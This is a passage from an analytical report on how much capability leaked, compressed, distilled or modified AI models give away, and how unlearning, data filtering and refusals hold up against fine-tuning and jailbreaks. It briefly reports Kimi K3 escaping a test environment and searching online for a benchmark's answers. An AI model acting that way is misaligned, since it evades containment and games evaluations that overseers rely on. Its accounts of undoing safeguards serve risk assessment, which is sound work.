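or 5.6 terabytes (TB). At 4 bits it needs 1.4 TB, plus a little extra for the scaling factors that compressed files contain. The smaller file would fit in the memory of about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, instead of 70.

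A compressed model would also be easier to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, assumes that the size of leading models makes theft easier to notice or prevent. At one gigabit per second, copying 5.6 TB takes more than twelve hours, while copying 1.4 TB takes about three. The thief would first have to compress the file inside the developer's network, unless the developer already keeps a compressed version.

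Compression can leave a model's capability almost intact. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) tested this on OPT-175B, an open model from Meta with 175 billion weights. With 16-bit weights, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.34 (lower is better). Simply rounding every weight to 4 bits raised this to 10.54, while their method, which adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error, raised it only to 8.37. At 3 bits, their method still gave 8.68, but simple rounding gave about 7,300, which means the model had collapsed. Whether a compressed model still works therefore depends on the skill of whoever compresses it as well as on the number of bits. An average over Wikipedia text may hide larger losses on long or unusual tasks.

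These results are one reason the capability given away in a leak isn't proportional to the number of bytes leaked. Suppose each weight were a four-digit number such as 0.4731. A leak of the first two digits of every weight would be a compressed copy of the model that would probably run almost as well as the original. A file containing only the last two digits would be just as large but practically worthless.

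A compressed copy of a strong but older Mistral model leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had put it online. People could run it immediately. Some converted it back to 16 bits per weight so that ordinary training software would accept it, but this didn't restore the digits lost in compression. RAND writes that one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly at least once and "arguably" twice, citing this leak and the 2023 LLaMA leak.

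### Missing layers and experts

Each layer of a language model makes a fairly small change to a long list of numbers that passes through the whole model. Neighbouring layers in the middle therefore receive similar lists, and the model often still works without some of them. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the run of layers that changed the list least, then gave the shortened model a little further training. Models from Meta's Llama 2 family kept most of their score on a multiple-choice knowledge test until about 45% to 55% of the layers had been removed, when the score fell abruptly to the level of guessing. For Alibaba's Qwen models, this drop came at about 20%.

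A thief with a random selection of layers would do much worse than the researchers, who had the whole model when they chose what to remove and kept the layers at both ends. If only the first half of a model leaks, its output is a list of numbers that the missing layers would have turned into words. If only the second half leaks, the thief has no suitable input for it. The test was also forgiving, because the model only had to pick one letter. An early mistake in a long program can ruin everything that follows, so a model probably loses the ability to write one after fewer layers are removed.

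Many of the largest models also divide their layers into experts, sub-networks of which the model uses only a few for each token. Suppose a layer uses eight experts per token and a random half of the layer's experts leak. All eight that a token needs would be available only about once in 256 times, and each token passes through dozens of such layers. The holder could help by making the model choose only from the leaked experts, but these were trained to handle different material.

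An arbitrary half of the weights may therefore be useless on its own, but it can still save a lot of training. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and has to learn everything about language. Someone with half the layers can add new layers with random weights and train the combination, which starts with much of that learning already done. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured the saving for a related case in *Sheared LLaMA*. They cut a 7-billion-weight model down to 2.7 and 1.3 billion weights and trained the results further. The smaller models outperformed open models of similar size and took about 3% of the computing power needed to train such models from scratch.

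That figure overstates the saving from most leaks because the researchers could choose which weights to keep. It is also the saving on building a small model, and matching the original 7-billion-weight model would have taken more training.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary customer access to reconstruct the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the layer's width, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make this harder.

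The last layer of a large model is a tiny part of it. In the LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, which Carlini and colleagues also tested, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. The method didn't recover the exact weights, because the reconstructed layer matches the original only after a further mathematical transformation that an outsider doesn't know. It mainly reveals the model's width, which is a clue to its overall size. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper, but it measures how many dimensions that layer really uses and doesn't recover its weights. This line of research shows that a closed service can leak parameters at all, which surprised people in 2024, but it hasn't produced anything that somebody could run.

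### A model without its later training

A base model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, but it hasn't yet learned to be an assistant. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) divides training into three stages. A model first learns language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world, then specialised knowledge such as code or medicine, and finally behaviours such as following instructions and working through mathematical problems. Microsoft AI (2026) similarly describes the base model behind its MAI-Thinking-1 as broadly knowledgeable, but says its training had not yet determined how it should behave, tackle long tasks or decide how much computing to spend on an answer.

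A leaked base model contains most of the knowledge in the developer's finished model and produces few or no refusals. Someone who wants a fact can often get it by writing the start of a document that would state the fact next. Getting the model to carry out a cyberattack over several hours is much harder, because that depends on later training that the base model hasn't had.

The files leaked from LLaMA were complete, but the models were base models. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and Brammer (2023) reports in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* that the weights appeared online one week after Meta began taking requests. Brammer grades access to models on seven levels, from fully closed to fully open, and treats downloads for approved applicants and downloads for everyone as separate levels. The leak moved LLaMA from the first of these two levels to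 the second without any decision by Meta.

The training that a leaked base model lacks was a smaller part of a model in 2023 than it is now. To make MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI trained its base model with reinforcement learning for thousands of steps per run, without first training it on anyone's reasoning traces. It also trained separate specialist models for science, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. A thief who had only the base model would have to repeat this work, or find a shortcut such as distillation, to get the equivalent of MAI-Thinking-1.

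### Leaks without weights

The best-documented leaks of 2026 contained no weights. On 26 October, Xint, a company that looks for security flaws, disclosed that it had extracted raw reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that the method worked at every level of reasoning effort Xint tried. OpenAI had confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Academic researchers had found a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the summer, but OpenAI's August fixes did not cover Xint's method.

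Xint argued that its technique made it possible to distill OpenAI's best models on a large scale, but it didn't report training a model on the traces. Townsend (2026) claims in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw could make it cheaper to distill a rival model. That is plausible, since raw traces include the abandoned approaches and corrections that a polished answer leaves out, but it is still unclear how much cheaper it would be.

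OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study in which copies of one pretrained student model learned from a teacher model's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some students saw the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Others saw what a customer normally sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. After initial fine-tuning, the students with the exact traces usually did better. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish account of the study, further training mostly removed this lead. The students with the traces then stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the others did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* explains that this budget is the computing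 a model may use while it works on a task.

OpenAI wants to justify hiding traces, so it has an incentive to emphasise their value, which makes its own mixed result fairly credible. That result suggests that a leak of traces often gives away little more than an ordinary account does. But the exception matters for misuse, because an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to spend heavily on it.

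The campaign against OpenAI described in the first section was an attempt to get traces for real use. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on two days in July 2026. OpenAI said they were "not necessarily successful". If every request had yielded one trace, the traces would have amounted to 2% of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its small students. That is enough to teach a narrow skill but probably not to transform a large model. OpenAI's defences were weak for some time afterwards. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover earlier reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

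It is unclear whether any of this reached a finished model. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes an experiment from the August research in which researchers gave open-weight models the first few words of traces recovered from closed ones. Kimi K3 often continued them much as the originals did, while a DeepSeek model and an American one showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers concluded that this "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 was distilled.

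Leaked documents give away less. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that draft announcements among them described an unreleased model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities. Competitors learned that the model existed and roughly what it was good at, but couldn't run it or train on it.

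Leaked code can be more useful than this, because it may show how a developer trains its models or what software it builds around them. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the plan for how its weights fit together, is so small that an engineer could memorize it and leave with it. The architecture produces nothing on its own, but someone who had stolen the weights would need it to run them. They might be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

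### The cost a leak saves

These leaks have no unit in common, since a trace contains no weights and a base model can't be scored fairly as an assistant. One way to compare them is to ask how much less the holder now has to spend to reach a given capability. The first section used C(k) for the best score a holder can reach with a budget of k. Here we start from the score and ask for the budget. For a target score c, let k₀ be the least that the holder would have to spend to reach c without the leak, and k_L the least with it. The share of the cost saved is

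(k₀ − k_L) / k₀

It is 0 if the leak doesn't help and 1 if the holder can reach the target at no cost. It can't be negative, because the holder can always ignore the leaked material.

The share given away is close to 1 for a complete leak that includes the architecture. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens once someone has the weights. The share is close to 0 for the one layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered.

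DeepSeek's published costs give a rough estimate of how much a leaked base model could save a thief. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the computing cost of V3 at about $5.6 million, and the company's 2025 article in *Nature* puts the cost of turning the V3 base model into R1 at $294,000. If the base model had leaked just before that last stage, a thief who knew DeepSeek's method could have reached R1's level for $294,000 instead of about $5.9 million, a saving of 95%. Both figures exclude staff, failed experiments and most of the research. The percentage saved would probably be lower for a base model today, because developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning.

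The measure gives sensible results in these cases and shows why file size is misleading, but its result depends on the score someone needs. A compressed copy that scores 78 where the original scored 80 saves the full cost for someone who needs 75, but someone who needs 80 still has to pay for repairs.

The right target, c, depends on the risk being assessed. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, was asked whether stolen weights lose their value once better models appear. He thought the arrival of better models mattered for economic competition between countries, although a theft might still put the thief years ahead. He thought it mattered much less for misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. So for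 misuse, c should be the score that the harmful task requires, even if the best models have long since passed it.

A more serious weakness is that the cost depends on who has the leaked model. Suppose a base model leaks and needs $5 million of further training to reach some dangerous capability. A company with plenty of chips but no good model of its own would otherwise have spent $100 million, so it saves 95%. A rival developer whose own model is already close to that capability would otherwise have spent $6 million, so it saves 17%. A criminal group that can't train models at all has no finite cost with or without the leak, so the formula is undefined.

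The value of traces also depends on who has them. An archive is worth much more to a developer than to a group with a few laptops. For a company that can't buy enough chips at any price, it would be better to measure the saving in computing time than in money.

A figure for the cost saved is therefore of little use without a stated type of holder and a target. It makes sense to assume the most able holder if the material has spread publicly, as with open weights, and the actual thief if one thief has kept it private.

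Separate leaks can also save a holder more in combination than the sum of what each saves alone. The first half of a model's layers might save 30% of the cost and the second half 20%, but together they are the whole model and save nearly all of the cost. Weights and the architecture needed to run them also save more together than separately. A developer that judges each leak on its own could dismiss several as minor and miss that somebody has collected them all.

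## Reused and altered models: what is lost, restored and added

An unaltered copy of an open-weight model has the same weights as the original, so it keeps all of the original's capability. A test result for one copy holds for every other copy run with the same software and settings. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3, for example, has the same model that Irregular ran on its own machines for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found K3 particularly effective at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack by adapting publicly known techniques.

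Holders can usually alter the model as well. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's licence for K3's successor lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute it. A developer can also make a model less able to do harm before publishing it.

### Suppressing knowledge and leaving it out

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge largely intact. Developers can try to remove specific knowledge through further training, called unlearning. One version, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject but leaves its activity on other subjects unchanged. The model then tends to answer questions on that subject badly instead of declining them. Alternatively, developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns the material.

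In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to filter out biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to about 8% of the main training data. The strictest filter discarded all flagged documents. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the data for the last part of training and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

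A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge if the test is easy to game. On the original multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their performance on other subjects did not noticeably drop. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version.

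The difference was bigger when the team trained the models further on unrelated text from Wikipedia. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained the biology, but the filtered models didn't. Since the filtered models learned no biology from this text, the other models must have had the knowledge already, and circuit breaking had only blocked access to it. Someone can therefore undo a refusal or an unlearning procedure just by disrupting it, whereas the holder of a filtered model has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

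The holder can also put the material in the model's prompt instead of training the model on it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the summary of a relevant scientific paper, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking was more effective against this, and models with both protections did best overall, but none withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The team notes that anyone who can find such documents can also read them without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long task, where the hard part is often to see which of many documents matters and how to apply it.

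### The cut in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI reported filtering the data for a much larger model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the skill to security-related text in the training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it meant to publish but kept general coding tasks. Its stated aim was to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability.

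Moonshot measured the effect on an unpublished in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A comparable version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified the results when Moonshot announced them.

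A cut of 9.5 points can look small or large, depending on the measure. The released version keeps about 90% of the other version's score (81.0/90.5). With K3 as the starting model, it keeps 83% of the improvement, or (81.0 − 33.3)/(90.5 − 33.3). But it fails 19.0% of the tasks, twice the 9.5% failure rate of the version without the cuts.

The difference may also be due to chance. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, reproduces Moonshot's table of results, which includes two rivals' scores on the same test. Counting the three above, all five scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 7 for K3, 12 for Z.AI's GLM-5.3, 17 for the released K3.1 Pro, 18 for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and 19 for K3.1 Pro without the cuts. The test could also have a multiple of 21 tasks. If it has only 21, the released K3.1 Pro completed two fewer than the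 version without the cuts, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much.

If the difference is real, its importance depends on which tasks the model lost and whether it lost them for good or just needs more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that solved 81% within three attempts would solve about 89% within four, and an extra attempt costs little on one's own machine. The importance also depends on the attacker's purpose. A criminal who will take any victim can move on to the next flaw, so a model that succeeds four times out of five is almost as useful as one that succeeds nine times out of ten. A spy who needs to get into one particular system may have only one flaw to work with, so the lower success rate matters more.

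The cut was probably modest because Moonshot filtered only the later training, which left K3.1 Pro with whatever security knowledge K3 had. Writing an exploit also depends less on particular facts than on reading code closely and persisting through failed attempts, and general coding tasks train both.

Z.AI, by contrast, deliberately added data and tasks that rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model became so good at finding and exploiting them that the company delayed publishing its weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet GLM-5.3 solved only 57.1% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, far fewer than K3.1 Pro solved with its security data removed. Moonshot designed the test and had an interest in the result, but the comparison suggests that a model's general coding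 ability can matter more than whether its later training included security material.

Outsiders have been able to test the released model since early November, when Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports an early independent test in which the model declined almost all direct requests for harmful help, but its refusals were easy to get around. The test measured the model's willingness to help and doesn't show whether the filtering reduced its ability.

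In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Moonshot reports a score of 74.7% for K3.1 Pro in the table that IT之家 reproduces. If that is right, K3.1 Pro nearly matches the July average of those American models, even after the cut.

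However, Moonshot may have used different settings from the two institutes, and the benchmark evidently gives partial credit. K3 didn't manage to run code of its choosing on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so on an average of 20. Models with similar percentages could therefore differ in how many attacks they complete. The institutes could measure K3.1 Pro's strength by repeating their test on it. To measure the cut's effect, they would also need the version without it, which the release doesn't include.

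### Recovery curves

Even a reliable score for K3.1 Pro would only describe the model as Moonshot published it. A recovery curve shows how a model's capability rises with the effort somebody puts into restoring it. The first section wrote C(k) for the best score a holder could reach with a budget of k. Here it helps to split the budget into money m, data d and skill s, and to write the score as

C(m, d, s)

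C(0, 0, 0) is the retained capability, which is what the model can do when no money, data or skill is added. These three are poor substitutes for one another. Someone with money can rent chips and hire engineers, but may not be able to buy good data on a subject that few people write about openly.

Two models can have the same score on release day and very different recovery curves. The made-up figures below show two versions of a model that would have scored 75 on a dangerous subject if its developer had done nothing to lower the score.

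| Spent on restoration | Score after unlearning | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 |
| $100 | 65 | 32 |
| $10,000 | 72 | 45 |
| $1 million | 75 | 70 |

If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, filtering protects against someone with $10,000 but not someone with $1 million, while unlearning doesn't protect against someone with even $100. A claim that a model resists tampering should therefore specify the attacker's budget.

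The evidence on unlearning suggests that removed capability returns quickly once fine-tuning begins. O'Brien and colleagues review earlier methods of making models resist tampering, including unlearning, and report that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps (small adjustments of the weights) or fewer. Their own models, trained on filtered data, still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That was more than ten times better than the methods that developers apply after the main training.

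Financially, though, this is a small budget. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. A bigger model would cost more to attack, and the team already had a collection of suitable text, which a real attacker might have to assemble. But 305 million tokens is also only 0.06% of the models' original training data. The experiments are good evidence that the curve for filtered data starts out fairly flat, but not that it stays flat at a hundred times the budget.

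Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it studied what a well-funded attacker could do with the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, run large-scale reinforcement learning and collect specialist data, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The team then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

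The researchers reduced the model's refusals to almost zero and preserved its general abilities. On one test of long biology answers, the released model scored 0 because it refused to reply, while the altered version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Much of this increase came from the model answering questions it had previously refused, not from greater capability. Further training on biology and on using a web browser did add some capability. Even so, the model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point.

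Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The model improved slightly on professional-level hacking puzzles, though the gain could be due to chance, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. It had never refused these tasks, so the training could not help by making it more willing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

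OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group concluded gpt-oss hadn't reached the company's "High" level of capability in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to publish the model, but Wallace and colleagues are open about where they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small, their agent software was simple, and they didn't try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

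Kimi K3's later history is a reason not to generalise from the poor result on cyberattacks. Before any cuts, further training raised K3's score on Moonshot's exploit test from 33.3% to 90.5%. Moonshot hasn't said what this cost, and the attacker whom Wallace and colleagues imagined might not have managed it. But the gain came with training on many kinds of task, which one would expect to fix the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back. Since K3's weights are public, another well-equipped company could try the same. This would be an addition in the terms of the first section, because K3 never had the ability before.

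The study of gpt-oss also shows that filtering out only part of the relevant data can have little effect. OpenAI had cut several sets of biology-related training data by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little from putting the data back. If so, it is because the model lost so little to begin with. A model trained on fifty documents containing a fact, instead of a hundred, will probably still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues got much larger effects by deliberately filtering too much.

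### Gains after release

A holder can also get more out of a model without changing its weights. The model may do better with a web browser, specialist security programs, or better agent software, which lets it plan, use tools and check results over many steps. The holder can also let it work longer on each task.

A recent AISI test suggests how much time can matter. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped each run after an hour, it would probably have recorded only failures.

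AISI described these results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better agent software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve them. But the test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

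New models can make old ones more useful too. In *deepseek v4 thinks different*, Lebovic (2026) tested open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins with budgets of 5 and 25 million tokens. DeepSeek v4 Pro was weaker than the older GLM 5.1, but the two approached the scenarios differently, and together they could exploit more flaws than either could alone. Someone assessing GLM 5.1 on its release day couldn't have tested this combination.

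Extra computation doesn't always help. Wallace and colleagues asked gpt-oss the same biology questions many times and took the most common answer to each, which didn't improve its score. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not.

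A model's score on release day is usually a lower bound on its ability, because a holder can later use methods that the evaluators didn't try. But the score may be higher than the model's real ability if the model cheated, or if it got lucky on a short test. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked for a benchmark's answers online.

### Holders who lack skill or hardware

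Many people who download a model can't do most of this. IT之家 points out that K3.1 Pro is far too big to run on a single consumer machine, even when compressed. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The low end of the recovery curve is therefore the relevant part for an ordinary person working alone with a model.

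Holders can rent the hardware they lack. IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026) reports that Huawei supported K3.1 Pro on its AI servers from the day the weights came out. Companies with those servers could therefore offer the model to others at once. Moonshot's own service charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. At those prices, the 73.1 million tokens of the median GPT-6.2 Astra run would cost between $146 and $731. Moonshot can monitor customers on its own service, but its licence lets other companies host the model. They need a special agreement only if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year.

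Skill is harder to rent, but its scarcity gives less protection when skilled people share their work. They often share models whose refusals have been removed, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of these "abliterated" models. But a group that had spent a million dollars training a model for attacks would have good reasons to keep it secret, so an unskilled holder probably wouldn't benefit from that work. This protection would last only as long as every such group kept its model secret.

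## Compared with what: absolute danger, added danger and distance from the frontier

How much a model's recovery curve should worry us depends on whether we compare the model with what the harmful task requires, with the other tools people already have, or with the best models in the world.

### Three reference points

The absolute danger of a model is the harm people could do with it, regardless of what other models exist. A company that loses its customer records to a hacker is no better off because the hacker could have used a different model. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security therefore needs this measure. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes draft export controls from China's government that take this approach. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware because attackers could use it against infrastructure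 and government systems.

The added danger of a model, or its marginal risk, is the harm people could do with it minus the harm they could do without it. The best argument for this measure is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding this one does little to hinder criminals and prevents honest users from using it.

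Distance from the frontier is usually expressed as lag, or how long ago the best models were as good as the model in question. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Lag is the only one of these measures that gives a rough forecast of when capabilities now behind safeguards will be available without them.

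Evaluators often mix the three. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.AI model, was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This suggests that GLM-5.2 gave attackers something new, even though it was well behind the frontier. A company could not tell from this judgement whether GLM-5.2 could break into its network.

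The three measures can also rank the same models differently. The table shows scores for three imaginary open-weight models on a test of some dangerous skill.

| Model | Released | Score | Best freely available score before it | Added | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 50 | 45 | 5 | 1 month |
| B | A year after A | 68 | 50 | 18 | 9 months |
| C | Two months after B | 70 | 68 | 2 | 5 months |

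C is the most dangerous in absolute terms, B added the most danger, and A was closest to the frontier. A government that could have stopped only one of these releases should have stopped B. A company planning its defences today should plan for C. A's release gave defenders the least warning, even though it is the weakest of the three.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. ExploitBench was one of the two kinds of task they used.

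ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to achieve a series of increasingly serious results. It first has to reach the faulty code and make it crash, then read and write memory that should be off limits, then control the order in which the program runs its instructions. The final step is arbitrary code execution, which means the model can run any code the attacker chooses.

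The other task, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

NIST published most of the results below, and the 76.2% average comes from Shen's news report on the assessment.

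| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The institutes call the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and their overall estimate of its cyber capability is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through it. NIST describes no attempt to fine-tune K3 for attacks, so the results are estimates of C(0) in the notation of the first section.

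The samples are also small. A model that achieved arbitrary code execution on 7% of such flaws would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. One complete attack in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%.

For absolute danger, the complete attack is the most important result. NIST concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. A success rate of one in ten is enough for a criminal with many possible victims, because 22 independent attempts at that rate would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Nothing in the results suggests that K3 could take over an up-to-date browser. Irregular found a similar limit when it asked K3 to look for flaws in real targets. The model made progress but produced no verified result.

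The American models are mostly the wrong comparison for measuring added danger. The institutes tested them with safeguards off to measure their maximum capability, but customers get them with safeguards on. In July 2026, a criminal could perhaps have tricked one of them into helping occasionally, but could certainly have downloaded GLM-5.2. K3 scored about 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got six steps further in the simulated network, though The Decoder points out that neither model achieved a full exploit. K3 was also the first open-weight model with a verified success on Irregular's own multi-stage attack scenarios, where GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but solved none. K3 therefore mainly added the persistence to finish a long attack.

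How much that helps depends on the attacker's skill. An expert could already complete The Last Ones in a few days of work, so K3 would mostly save them time. A novice might gain the ability to carry out the whole attack. The assessment had no human participants, so it didn't measure how much either would gain.

K3 looks least worrying when we measure its distance from the frontier. Shen's headline described it as "well behind US rivals", while TechInformed focused on the network attack that K3 had completed. Both accounts are accurate, but someone who read only one would get a very different idea of K3 from someone who read only the other. Irregular's past results suggest a gap of roughly half a year. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and K3 followed in July.

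### How evaluators estimate lag

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines the lag of a model released on date D with a score of S as

lag = D − T(S)

where T(S) is the date on which a closed model first scored at least S. On a general index of capabilities, GLM-5.2 scored 51, as GPT-5.4 had done 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The lag of 3.4 months describes how long ago the frontier was at 51 and leaves out how far it has moved since.

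UK AISI matches models in a similar way, but on cyber tests. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks.

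The 4-to-7-month range describes the best open model, and others can trail by more. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

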